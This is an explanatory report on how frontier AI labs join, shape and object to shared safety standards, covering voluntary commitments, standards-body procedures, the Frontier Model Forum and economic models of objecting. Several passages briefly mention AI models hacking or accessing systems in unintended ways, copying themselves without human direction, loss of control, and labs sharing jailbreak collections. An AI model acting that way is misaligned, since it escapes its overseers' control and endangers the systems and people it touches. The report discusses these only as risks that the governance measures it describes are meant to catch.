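# How frontier AI labs take part in shared safety standards: incentives, disclosure and objections

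## Shared safety frameworks for frontier AI and who has joined them

Since 2023, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models have made public promises about how they will test them for severe dangers, such as help with building biological weapons, and what they will do if they find any. Companies make some of these promises alone, in policies they write and can change themselves. At the invitation of a government or, in one recent case, a king, they make others alongside their rivals.

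A *frontier developer*, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A *safety framework* is one company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Titles vary (OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Policy), but the documents share much of their structure. The idea originated in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks, all that METR counted at the time.

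Nine of the twelve contain *capability thresholds*, which are stated levels of model ability at which specified safeguards are required. In version 2 of OpenAI's framework, which METR examined in December 2025, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures the help against what the same person could do with the tools of 2021, so the baseline stays fixed as AI products improve. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must have security controls during development and robust safeguards before release. The "Critical" level requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

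Other labs set their thresholds differently. Microsoft also has a level called "High", which covers similar help to someone with a science or engineering education. But it also covers helping an expert with a novel weapon, which OpenAI's scale includes only at Critical, and only if the new threat is highly dangerous. Google DeepMind considers how much additional harm, at severe scale, to expect from a model compared with a world without generative AI. xAI relies on quantitative benchmark scores. So two labs can mean different things when they report that a model is "below High".

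A *shared standard* is a threshold, test or practice that applies to several developers, whether they accept it voluntarily or a law imposes it. It can set the same threshold for every developer or require each developer to set its own. Almost all the standards in force today take the second approach. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework that describes the thresholds it uses, and to comply with that framework. The European Union's code of practice goes a little further by requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, with at least one tier beyond what the model has reached. Each company still decides where to set the tiers.

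### Drafting, signing and complying

News reports tend to say that companies have "backed" or "joined" a framework, which can mean different things, none of which implies the others. A company may have helped draft the text, which gave it a chance to change the wording and hear what its rivals wanted changed. It may have signed the framework, which is a public promise. Or it may comply with the framework by running the tests and applying the safeguards.

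The Dumfries House Principles are an example of people from AI companies helping to draft a framework that their companies did not sign. In September 2026, King Charles III brought AI executives together at Dumfries House in Scotland to see whether they could agree on a set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then ran confidential talks, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). The foundation published ten principles on 4 December at a reception in Buckingham Palace. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon had worked on the text, according to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026).

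Most of the ten principles are broad. They say that AI should serve people and the environment and be safe, honest and transparent by design, and that humans should keep responsibility where the stakes are highest. A few lines are more specific, including one quoted by The National: "developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The drafters wanted absolute limits on biological weapons, AI that copies itself without human direction, and attacks on critical systems, but they left those limits to a future international agreement. The principles set no capability threshold, and Ditchley said it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

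The best available account of whether the companies committed to anything is a weak one, Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), a blog post that draws on the BBC and the news agency PA. It reports that the companies helped draft the principles and, according to the BBC, agreed to them, but that none formally signed. Royal sources told PA that the companies had shown voluntary support by helping with the drafting and attending the palace. The principles have no enforcement and no reporting requirement, so compliance would be hard to define, let alone check.

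At the launch, the King said he had heard that the talks involved robust debate and at times disagreement, Infobae reported. It is not public who disagreed or about what. An *objection* is a stated disagreement with a draft or adopted standard, in public or in private, whether the complaint is that the standard is too strict, too lax or badly specified. *Silence* means taking part in a standard, or giving views on it when consulted, without stating a disagreement that one holds. *Abstention* means declining to sign or join, with or without reasons. Because the talks were private, outsiders cannot tell a company that argued for tougher wording and lost from one that never raised the matter.

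### The main frameworks

The current series of joint commitments began in the United States. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven leading AI companies, and that September it added eight more, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). After signing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit for discussion and joint work on AI safety, according to a 2024 article, *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year*. Governments have organized most of the joint efforts since then.

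| Framework | Date | Convener | Companies | Legal force | Who writes the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | The companies themselves | Founders Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; Amazon and Meta joined in 2024 | None | Each member |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | British and South Korean governments | 16 at first, then 4 more | Voluntary | Each company |
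| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | European Commission | Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Voluntary to sign; a way to show compliance with binding duties in the EU's AI Act | Each signatory, within the code's rules |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | White House | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Voluntary | Nobody so far; signatories are to meet on standards |
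| Paris call for AI safety and security | 9 November 2026 | French presidency | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | Voluntary | Nobody so far; signatories are to build a common evaluation framework |
| Dumfries House Principles | 4 December 2026 | King Charles III, with the Ditchley Foundation | No formal signatories; six companies named above took part | None | Nobody; absolute limits await international agreement |
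| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned | – | – | Not yet in operation | – |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies in every row that lists companies. Microsoft is missing from the White House accord, and Google is missing from the Paris call. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI made the Seoul commitments, but no Chinese company is on the accord or the Paris call, so these newer texts cover less of the field than the Seoul commitments did.

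The Paris call comes closest to promising a method that several labs would share. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which cites a statement by the French presidency, the signatories committed to creating a common framework for evaluating and managing the risks of advanced models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository. Developers also promised to report known capabilities and risks, let qualified independent experts assess their models, and have a means of shutting the models down.

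Company counts for the call differ because seven firms took part in the meeting and ten signed. The full list in the table comes from the Canadian prime minister's office, as reported in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway also signed. Several of the companies are not frontier developers, such as Synthesia, which makes AI video. The common framework is still only planned, and according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French communiqué gave neither a timetable nor a sanctions regime.

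### The Seoul commitments

The companies that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout each model's life, including before release. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, monitor how close its models were to those thresholds, and explain how it would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a model's risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Each company would also publish a safety framework covering these commitments before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

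The Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government where appropriate. A company could define its thresholds by model capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model. Companies did not have to publish details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit, but they were still expected to share those details with trusted actors. The commercial exemption implies that an honest account of a company's thresholds may be useful to its competitors.

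Signing the Seoul commitments has not always led to compliance. Twenty companies had signed by December 2025, but METR counted only twelve published frameworks, all from signatories. The other eight had nothing on METR's list ten months after the deadline. METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, though this is not automatically a breach, because the commitments allowed other kinds of threshold. The companies had also promised to stop in some circumstances, and the gaps there are more telling. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. Amazon and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, while Magic and NVIDIA had them only for halting development.

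Still, the commitments turned a practice that a few labs had begun voluntarily in 2023 into an expectation for twenty, and gave outsiders a list to check them against. They could not make the resulting thresholds comparable.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed a two-page accord subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

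Each company took on four commitments, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quoted at length:

1. It will run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. These cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must also ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
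2. It will empower an internal team to check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes whatever problems turn up.
3. It will work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls from outside.
4. It will designate an independent committee of its board of directors to oversee the arrangement, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensure that the company deals with the issues they identify.

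Each layer of checking presupposes that somebody has decided what the controls should catch and set a threshold for how much capability is too much. The four commitments do neither. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the accord also doesn't provide for a common auditor appointed by the government or a single testing method. Six companies could therefore satisfy it while each using a different auditor and a different test.

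The agreement has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, and said they would carry out the commitments regardless.

The accord's deadlines were set on 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories. CNA (2026) reported the timetable from a White House statement, listing SpaceX where the accord had listed xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor, and the companies are to announce a process for putting in place the internal controls, including controls that stop models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The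 deadline for the board committee is the least firm, as each company "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January to review compliance.

The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so a company may have to choose its auditor before it has decided what the auditor will measure. There may be a good practical reason for this order, since an experienced auditor could help write the standards, but it also means that companies will shape the standards and choose who checks them against those standards at about the same time. It is also unclear from the reported wording whether "minimum internal standards" means one minimum for all six companies or a separate minimum for each.

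If the accord produces a common threshold, it will probably come from another provision, under which the companies agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices". The people at those meetings will know better than almost anyone what the next models can do, and so which of them a proposed threshold would affect. But their closest competitors will also be there. A lab that calls a draft threshold too low may be right, and its objection may improve the draft, but it may also reveal to rivals that the lab's next model is about to cross that threshold.

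## Where a lab can raise an objection and who sees it

A lab that objects to a draft threshold wants the drafters to hear the objection, but may prefer that its competitors don't. Whether it can tell the drafters without also telling competitors depends on where it raises the objection. The main places are the formal standards bodies, government consultations, the drafting process for the EU's code of practice, and the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own nonprofit.

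| Channel | Who can propose text | Whose name is on an objection | Who can read it | Does anyone have to answer? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International standards (ISO and IEC) and European standards (CEN and CENELEC) | National standards bodies and the experts they nominate | The country's | Other national bodies | Yes | National bodies, by vote |
| American standards (developers accredited by ANSI) | The developer and its voting members; the public can comment | The objector's | The developer, then its voting members if the dispute continues | Yes, in writing and with reasons | The voting members |
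| NIST guidance | NIST staff; anyone can comment | The company's, or its trade association's | Anyone, if NIST or the commenter publishes it | No | NIST |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent chairs; participants could comment | The company's | The chairs and the EU's AI Office | Not individually | The chairs; the Commission and member states then judged the result |
| Frontier Model Forum | Members and Forum staff | Nobody's, in what the Forum publishes | Other members | No published rule | No published rule |

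### Formal standards bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write technical standards that companies and governments use worldwide, including some on AI. They did not produce any of the frameworks in the previous section, but their rules for handling disagreement, developed over decades, are much more detailed than anything the labs have agreed among themselves.

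The members of ISO and IEC committees are national standards bodies, one per country, so a company has no vote. It can try to get its employees nominated to the working group that writes a draft, and it can lobby its national body. For a new project to start, two-thirds of the committee's voting members must approve it, and at least four or five of them (depending on the committee's size) must supply experts. A no vote doesn't count unless the country justifies it.

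These rules come from the latest edition of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), which took effect on 5 October 2026, according to an ISO circular (ISO, 2026). Every project must now belong to a working group, partly so that members can see who is doing what. Projects have 36 months to reach approval, and international standards can get one extension of up to a year. That is slow for setting a capability threshold, because a lab may release several generations of models in that time.

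### The path of a negative vote

Suppose ISO and IEC were drafting a test of whether a model gives dangerous help with biology, and an American lab thought the test would flag harmless models. The lab would first have to persuade the committee that prepares the US position. Other AI companies can sit on that committee, so the lab's rivals might be the first to hear its reasons.

If the committee agrees, the objection goes onto a comment form with columns for the clause, the reason for the objection and the proposed wording. The form lists the country as the commenter, so delegates from Germany or Japan would see an American objection and might have to guess which company raised it.

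The first round of comments lasts eight weeks by default. The secretariat then has four weeks to compile the comments and send them to all the committee's members, and the committee must respond to every comment. The chair then judges whether there is consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Those who still object have a right to be heard, and the committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve the dispute. But objectors have no veto, and if the attempt fails, the leaders can record the opposition and carry on.

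The draft then goes to all the national bodies for a 12-week vote, called the enquiry. If the United States still finds the test unacceptable, it has to vote no and give technical reasons. It can't vote yes on condition that the test changes. It could vote yes and attach comments, but its vote would then count towards approval even if the committee rejected the comments.

The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members (countries that have committed to active work on the committee) are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count. For example, if only participating members vote and the result is 17 to 7, the draft meets the two-thirds rule but fails because 29 percent of the votes are against. If two of the seven countries had given no technical reasons, their votes wouldn't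 count, and the draft would pass 17 to 5.

Within 12 weeks of the vote, the secretariat sends the national bodies a report that reproduces every comment, with its own observations on each. The rules don't require it to publish the report. If the working group makes technical changes, the revised draft can go to a final six-week vote. By then it's too late for further technical changes, and the secretariat marks any new comments "noted for future consideration". A party that thinks the committee mishandled its objection can also appeal, with separate procedures for appeals against a subcommittee, a full technical committee and the management board above them.

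CEN and CENELEC, the European equivalents, also work through national bodies, though larger countries' votes carry more weight. Their joint AI committee is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the Commission recognises such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. An objection to a draft standard can therefore change what the law requires in practice.

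### American standards and the individual objector

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) gives individual objectors more protection in its rules for organizations that write American national standards. An organization must give a written decision, with reasons, to anyone who objects during public comment or through a negative vote. If the dispute continues, the organization must tell the objector about its appeals process and report the objection to the voting members so that they can respond or change their votes. In most cases it must also report the objection to ANSI's Board of Standards Review, which approves the final standard.

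ANSI also bars an organization from telling members who voted no that it will treat their votes as withdrawn unless they reply. A negative vote stands until the voter changes it. The organization also cannot dismiss a related comment because it is "procedural or philosophical" or offers no alternative wording. This second rule differs from the ISO rule on technical reasons, and it would help a lab that thinks a threshold rests on the wrong idea of risk but has no better number to propose.

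A lab can appeal to the Board only about procedure, although ANSI has the Board consider whether technical issues received due process. The lab could win because nobody dealt properly with its objection, but not because the answer it got was scientifically wrong.

### Government consultations

In a consultation, officials write a draft and ask the public what is wrong with it. Comments often go into a public docket, a file that anyone can read. The labs have commented this way to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that publishes technical guidance for industry.

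In July 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, released a draft of voluntary guidance titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). Dual-use models are those that could be useful both for legitimate work and for serious harm. Anyone could email comments on the draft, but the institute didn't have to respond because the guidance wasn't binding. U.S. agencies must generally respond to significant comments when they make binding rules.

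The labs commented jointly through the Frontier Model Forum (2024) in a five-page letter dated 9 September. They praised the draft's attention to security and its acknowledgement that misuse is hard to measure. They then raised four points in very polite language, writing that they "would welcome further elaboration" on two of them.

The first is about what to compare a model with. The draft told developers to estimate how much a model would help an attacker compared with other tools. The Forum wanted NIST to say explicitly whether this meant "marginal risk", the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with, for example, a search engine. The choice of measure can decide whether a model crosses a threshold, because a model that explains a dangerous technique clearly may add little risk if the same explanation is easy to find online. The Forum accepted that absolute risk may matter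 more in other cases, such as testing a system for harmful bias.

In its letter, the Forum asked NIST what expertise outside experts should have. For biological threats, it wanted people with formal training and laboratory experience, such as microbiologists and virologists. It also asked NIST to distinguish more clearly between a model and the system built around it, because a product can include safeguards that the underlying model lacks. Testing both shows how much the safeguards contribute.

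The most important objection was about disclosure. The draft said developers should document their tests in enough detail for others to reproduce them, and share their methods and results. The Forum replied that too much transparency could help attackers get around a model's protections, and that published test questions could end up in the training data of future models, making the tests less reliable. It suggested publishing only some of the questions. These are good reasons, but the letter doesn't mention commercial secrecy, even though detailed results could also help a competitor.

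The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a broader trade group, objected more directly. It wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" if they lacked technical guidance on how to carry them out. It also complained that the draft treated all dual-use models alike.

The institute released a second draft on 15 January 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes that matched the center's earlier requests, including more detail on timelines. But this doesn't show that the center's comment led to the changes, since others may have asked for the same thing or the officials may have thought of it themselves. An agency with no duty to reply can accept or ignore an objection without saying so, and the objector then has to infer the outcome from the next draft.

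Outsiders can learn more from comments when they know which company made them. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for views on the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), and companies filed responses in March 2026. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) compares the responses by company. Google called for benchmarks designed for agents. Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that existing federal definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an agent has permission to use a system and then causes harm. Anyone can now check whether these companies follow their own advice, and competitors can read their concerns.

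### The EU Code of Practice

The code of practice is a stopgap until formal European standards are ready. The AI Act allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, to invite providers to help draw up the code. Academics, civil society groups and other companies can support the work. Drafting began in September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants.

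Thirteen independent experts wrote the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of severe risks, technical measures against those risks, and how companies should govern them. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025. Participants discussed each draft in the working groups and sent written comments, and the chairs then decided what to change. Participants didn't vote on the text, and nobody had to answer each of their comments. Company comments generally became public only when the companies chose to publish them.

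Because the code would apply mainly to model providers, the AI Office also invited them to separate workshops with the chairs. It said it would share minutes with the other participants. Such meetings make sense because a provider may know that a proposed test would take months or give meaningless results, and it is more likely to explain why in a small group than in front of a thousand people. But the workshops also gave the companies extra access to the chairs, and they did little to keep a lab's reasons from its competitors, who were invited too.

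Once the code was final, the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, judged it adequate. A company that still disliked the text could decline to sign all or part of it, and some did.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum still had six members in May 2026. According to its *Our mission*, members fund it through fees, their representatives sit on its operating board, and it doesn't lobby. It helps write best practices and supports the development of standards.

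The Frontier Model Forum requires its members to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks, to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and to provide evidence that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. Members must also commit to taking part in the Forum's workshops, where a lab can raise a problem with a proposed test long before any government puts the test in a draft.

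The public sees only the finished documents. By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, three of them specifically about thresholds, but no workshop minutes or voting records. A typical brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), has no named author and doesn't attribute any view to a particular member.

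Members of the Frontier Model Forum also exchange information that they don't publish. In March 2025 all of them signed a voluntary agreement, described in the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as ways to get around their safeguards, and threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models. It also covers "capabilities of concern", which include help with biological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and the ability to act autonomously. Only members could receive the information.

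An objection to a draft threshold isn't in any of these categories, but the test results behind it may be. The agreement restricts what recipients can do with what they learn. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety and security, such as improving evaluations, strengthening safeguards and revising internal safety policies. Product design isn't one of them, but managers who know that a rival's model has a new ability can't easily forget it when planning their own next model. The same Forum brief warns that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear competitive disadvantage, legal liability or penalties from regulators.

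In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that Forum members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It says this helped the companies improve their models' security, and that the arrangement protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. The Forum also used the arrangement to develop guidance on how models should answer biology and cybersecurity questions that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. This is encouraging, but the update doesn't give the number of exchanges or say which companies contributed, and the claim of better security is the Forum's own.

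Some of the sharing also serves the members' commercial interests. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were using the Forum to exchange information about competitors who copy their models through distillation. Distillation is training a cheaper model on the answers of a more expensive one. Stopping this copying has a safety rationale, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it would also help the three companies keep their customers.

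### Objecting through a trade association

A company can object through a trade association without putting its name on the objection. The company tells the association's staff what it dislikes, the staff draft a comment that other members can accept, and the association submits it under its own name. The Frontier Model Forum's letter on AI 800-1 worked more or less like this. The Forum said its comments reflected "areas of consensus" and its own work, and it attributed none of them to a member.

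There are legitimate reasons for labs to object jointly. A joint letter saves an agency from reading six versions of the same point, and a technical problem that several labs have noticed is probably real. A company may also be more willing to admit that its tests are unreliable if the admission covers the whole industry.

But outsiders can't tell whether all the members cared about the objection or one member insisted and the others didn't mind. They can't compare the objection with what the lab behind it did later, for example by checking whether a lab that wanted less disclosure was about to release a model with worrying test results. A company could also support a strict rule in public while its association asks for a weaker one. And a consensus letter leaves out whatever the members disagreed about, which may be what a regulator most needs to hear. If one lab thought the disclosure rules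 in AI 800-1 were too weak, the letter wouldn't show it.

The Forum's other members may know who objected, because they helped write the letter. Speaking through the Forum therefore protects a lab from journalists, regulators and the public much better than from its competitors. If the lab mainly worries that rivals will learn about its next model, a confidential conversation with a government official would be safer.

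All this makes it hard to judge the Forum's independence. Some people in the AI safety community have asked how many full-time staff it has, whom they answer to, how large its budget is and what its workshops have changed. They point out that industry groups range from powerful, independent bodies to low-effort publicity, and that outsiders can't tell which kind a group is just from the fact that it exists. They complained that they couldn't tell which kind the Forum was, but didn't accuse it of being mere publicity. The full text of the information-sharing agreement doesn't appear to be public either, so outsiders can't check whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

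By the Frontier Model Forum's own account, its executive director reports to a board of representatives from its member companies, which also fund it, so the Forum isn't formally independent of them. Its 2023 launch announcement, *Our purpose*, promised an advisory board with a range of backgrounds and perspectives, and a 2024 version of its page *Our mission* still said that a global advisory board would inform its work. By September 2026 that page mentioned only the operating board. The advisory board may exist without appearing there, but if so, outsiders can't see who is on it.

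The Forum doesn't seem to have replied directly to the criticism. It would presumably say that it doesn't lobby, that it sets conditions for membership, and that companies share information only because it is kept confidential. The last point is a strong argument for keeping vulnerabilities secret, but a much weaker one for concealing which company asked the government for a weaker standard.

Where a lab raises an objection will matter more if the labs start to set rules for themselves. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Members can ignore a Forum brief they disagree with. If labs have to follow the new body's standards, a lab that loses an argument there will want a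 written answer and somewhere to appeal.

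## Why labs join, object or stay silent

A lab has to decide whether to take part in a shared standard and whether to say what it dislikes in the draft. Economists have studied both kinds of decision in other industries. Their models help explain what labs do, although nobody has measured what an actual lab gains or loses from either decision.

### What a lab gains by joining

The most obvious reason for a lab to take part is to influence the standard. The labs' existing frameworks define dangerous capabilities differently, so any common threshold will be closer to some labs' current practice than to others'. A lab that persuades the rest to adopt its own test has little to change. Labs that take part also learn early what a standard is likely to require. A company that attended the EU workshops could start preparing for the code of practice months before the final text appeared.

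Joining can also improve a lab's reputation. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

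This is an executive's account of his own company, and he gives no figures. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, whether or not those practices decided their choice. Rivals could therefore overestimate how much recruits care about such practices, but the mechanism would still work as long as rivals believed that recruits cared.

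A lab may also join because a standard would hurt its competitors more than it hurts the lab. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) presented the first formal model of this strategy. Earlier theory about how firms drive out competitors focused on predatory pricing, where a firm sells at a loss until its rival gives up. That is expensive, and the rival may not believe the firm will keep it up. Raising a rival's costs avoids both problems because the rival cuts its output and raises its prices right away, so the firm can profit even if nobody leaves the market.

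Suppose a standard requires every lab to screen its model's answers for help with weapons. Lab A has an efficient filter, so the rule costs it 1 cent per query, while Lab B pays 3 cents. If B raises its price by 2 cents, A can do the same without losing customers to B, and it earns 1 cent more per query. A would therefore support the standard even though it raises A's costs.

Many safety costs don't depend on how much people use a model. A laboratory study of biological risk costs about the same for a model with a million users as for one with a billion. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional literature concentrated on costs that rise with output, as the cost of the filter does. Their paper studies fixed costs instead. Fixed costs are harder for a small lab to bear, and they can keep a newcomer out of the market.

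Critics who call joint safety standards a cartel have something like this in mind, but the theory establishes only a motive. A rule may cost Lab B more because B had neglected its safeguards, which the rule is meant to correct. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also asks that any decision about which developers must provide safety analyses spare smaller ones "unnecessary compliance burden". A lab trying to burden small rivals would be unlikely to ask for that, though Anthropic gives up little by writing it.

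### Getting ahead of the law

Companies may also restrain themselves so that the public won't demand something stricter. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled politics as a market that consumers can enter at a cost, since they have to organize, inform themselves and lobby. If companies volunteer some of what consumers want, a law would add less, and campaigning for one may no longer be worth the cost.

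For example, suppose a law would be worth 12 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 5. The public would gain a net 7, so it campaigns. Now suppose the companies volunteer a weaker measure worth 8. The law would add only 4, which is less than the campaign costs, so the public doesn't campaign. It ends up with 8 instead of 7, and the companies avoid the stricter rule. The working-paper version of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* gives conditions under which self-regulation makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, counting the costs of influencing policy.

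In the example, the public is better off only if the companies keep their word. If they drop the voluntary measure after the campaign ends, the public has to pay for another campaign.

The model's prediction has some support outside AI. Maxwell and colleagues found that companies released fewer toxic chemicals where the threat of regulation was greater, as measured by membership in conservation groups. The measure is indirect, since places with many conservationists may also have customers who prefer cleaner companies. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek much stricter environmental rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined, so a lab that joins has a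 reason to want its rivals to join too.

Voluntary AI frameworks haven't clearly held back legislation, and some became models for it. California, New York and the EU began to require developers to publish frameworks similar to Anthropic's, which Anthropic (2026) counts as a success of its policy. Amodei now wants federal legislation too. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes him as writing that law is "the only way to ensure widespread compliance". This support for legislation doesn't fit the theory that labs regulate themselves to avoid laws. It is compatible with a motive to raise rivals' costs, because a lab that already follows a practice loses little when the law requires it of everyone.

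### What a lab risks by joining

A lab that joins a strict standard may have to pay for tests and safeguards, release its models later and reveal information to competitors. Anthropic's recent decisions give some idea of the first two burdens, although it made them independently of any shared standard. In November 2026 it announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It had already moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow, according to UA.News.

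Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Anthropic's warning to investors, in its prospectus, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". It also quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

Such delays may become harder for Anthropic now that it has public shareholders. Legal experts told NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that commercial demands could cloud its judgment on decisions that might lower the share price, such as postponing a risky model. Anthropic's shares instead rose about 7 percent on the day the delay made headlines, Tech Trenches reports. But an index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the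 rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

### When an objection is worth making

Once a lab has joined, it may find something wrong with the draft. Let Δp be the amount by which its objection would raise the chance of a better text, b the value of that better text to the lab, and c the cost of objecting. The cost includes whatever competitors learn from the objection and the ill will of people who liked the draft. A lab that considers only its own interests objects if:

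Δp × b > c

In a hypothetical case with illustrative numbers, five labs all think a proposed biology test would flag harmless models. An objection from any one of them would raise the chance of fixing the test by 0.3. The fix would be worth 10 to each lab, but a lab would lose 4 by objecting. Each lab can therefore expect to gain only 0.3 × 10 = 3 from objecting, which is less than it would lose, so all five stay silent.

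The five labs together would gain 15 from an objection that costs 4, but the lab making it would bear the whole cost and receive only a fifth of the benefit, or 3. Each lab would therefore stay silent, and the drafters might conclude that the labs were happy with the test.

A joint letter is one way to make objecting worthwhile. If the five labs shared the burden equally, each would bear 0.8 for an expected gain of 3. This helps explain why labs object through the Frontier Model Forum or a trade association. But a letter that every member can accept may be too vague to change anything. If it raised the chance of a fix by only 0.05, each lab's expected gain would be 0.5, less than its 0.8 share of the burden.

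### Waiting for another lab to object

Now suppose the loss from objecting falls to 2, perhaps because the drafters agree to hear objections in confidence. Any of the five labs would object if it were the only one affected, since the gain of 3 exceeds the loss of 2. But suppose also that a second objection adds nothing to the chance of a fix. Each lab would then prefer another lab to object, because it gains 3 if another lab does and only 3 − 2 = 1 if it objects itself.

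Diekmann (1985) analysed this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. A lab should stay silent if another lab will object, and object if no other lab will. The labs could agree that one of them will speak, but each would want it to be another lab. Without such an agreement, the natural solution for identical labs is for each to object with the same probability.

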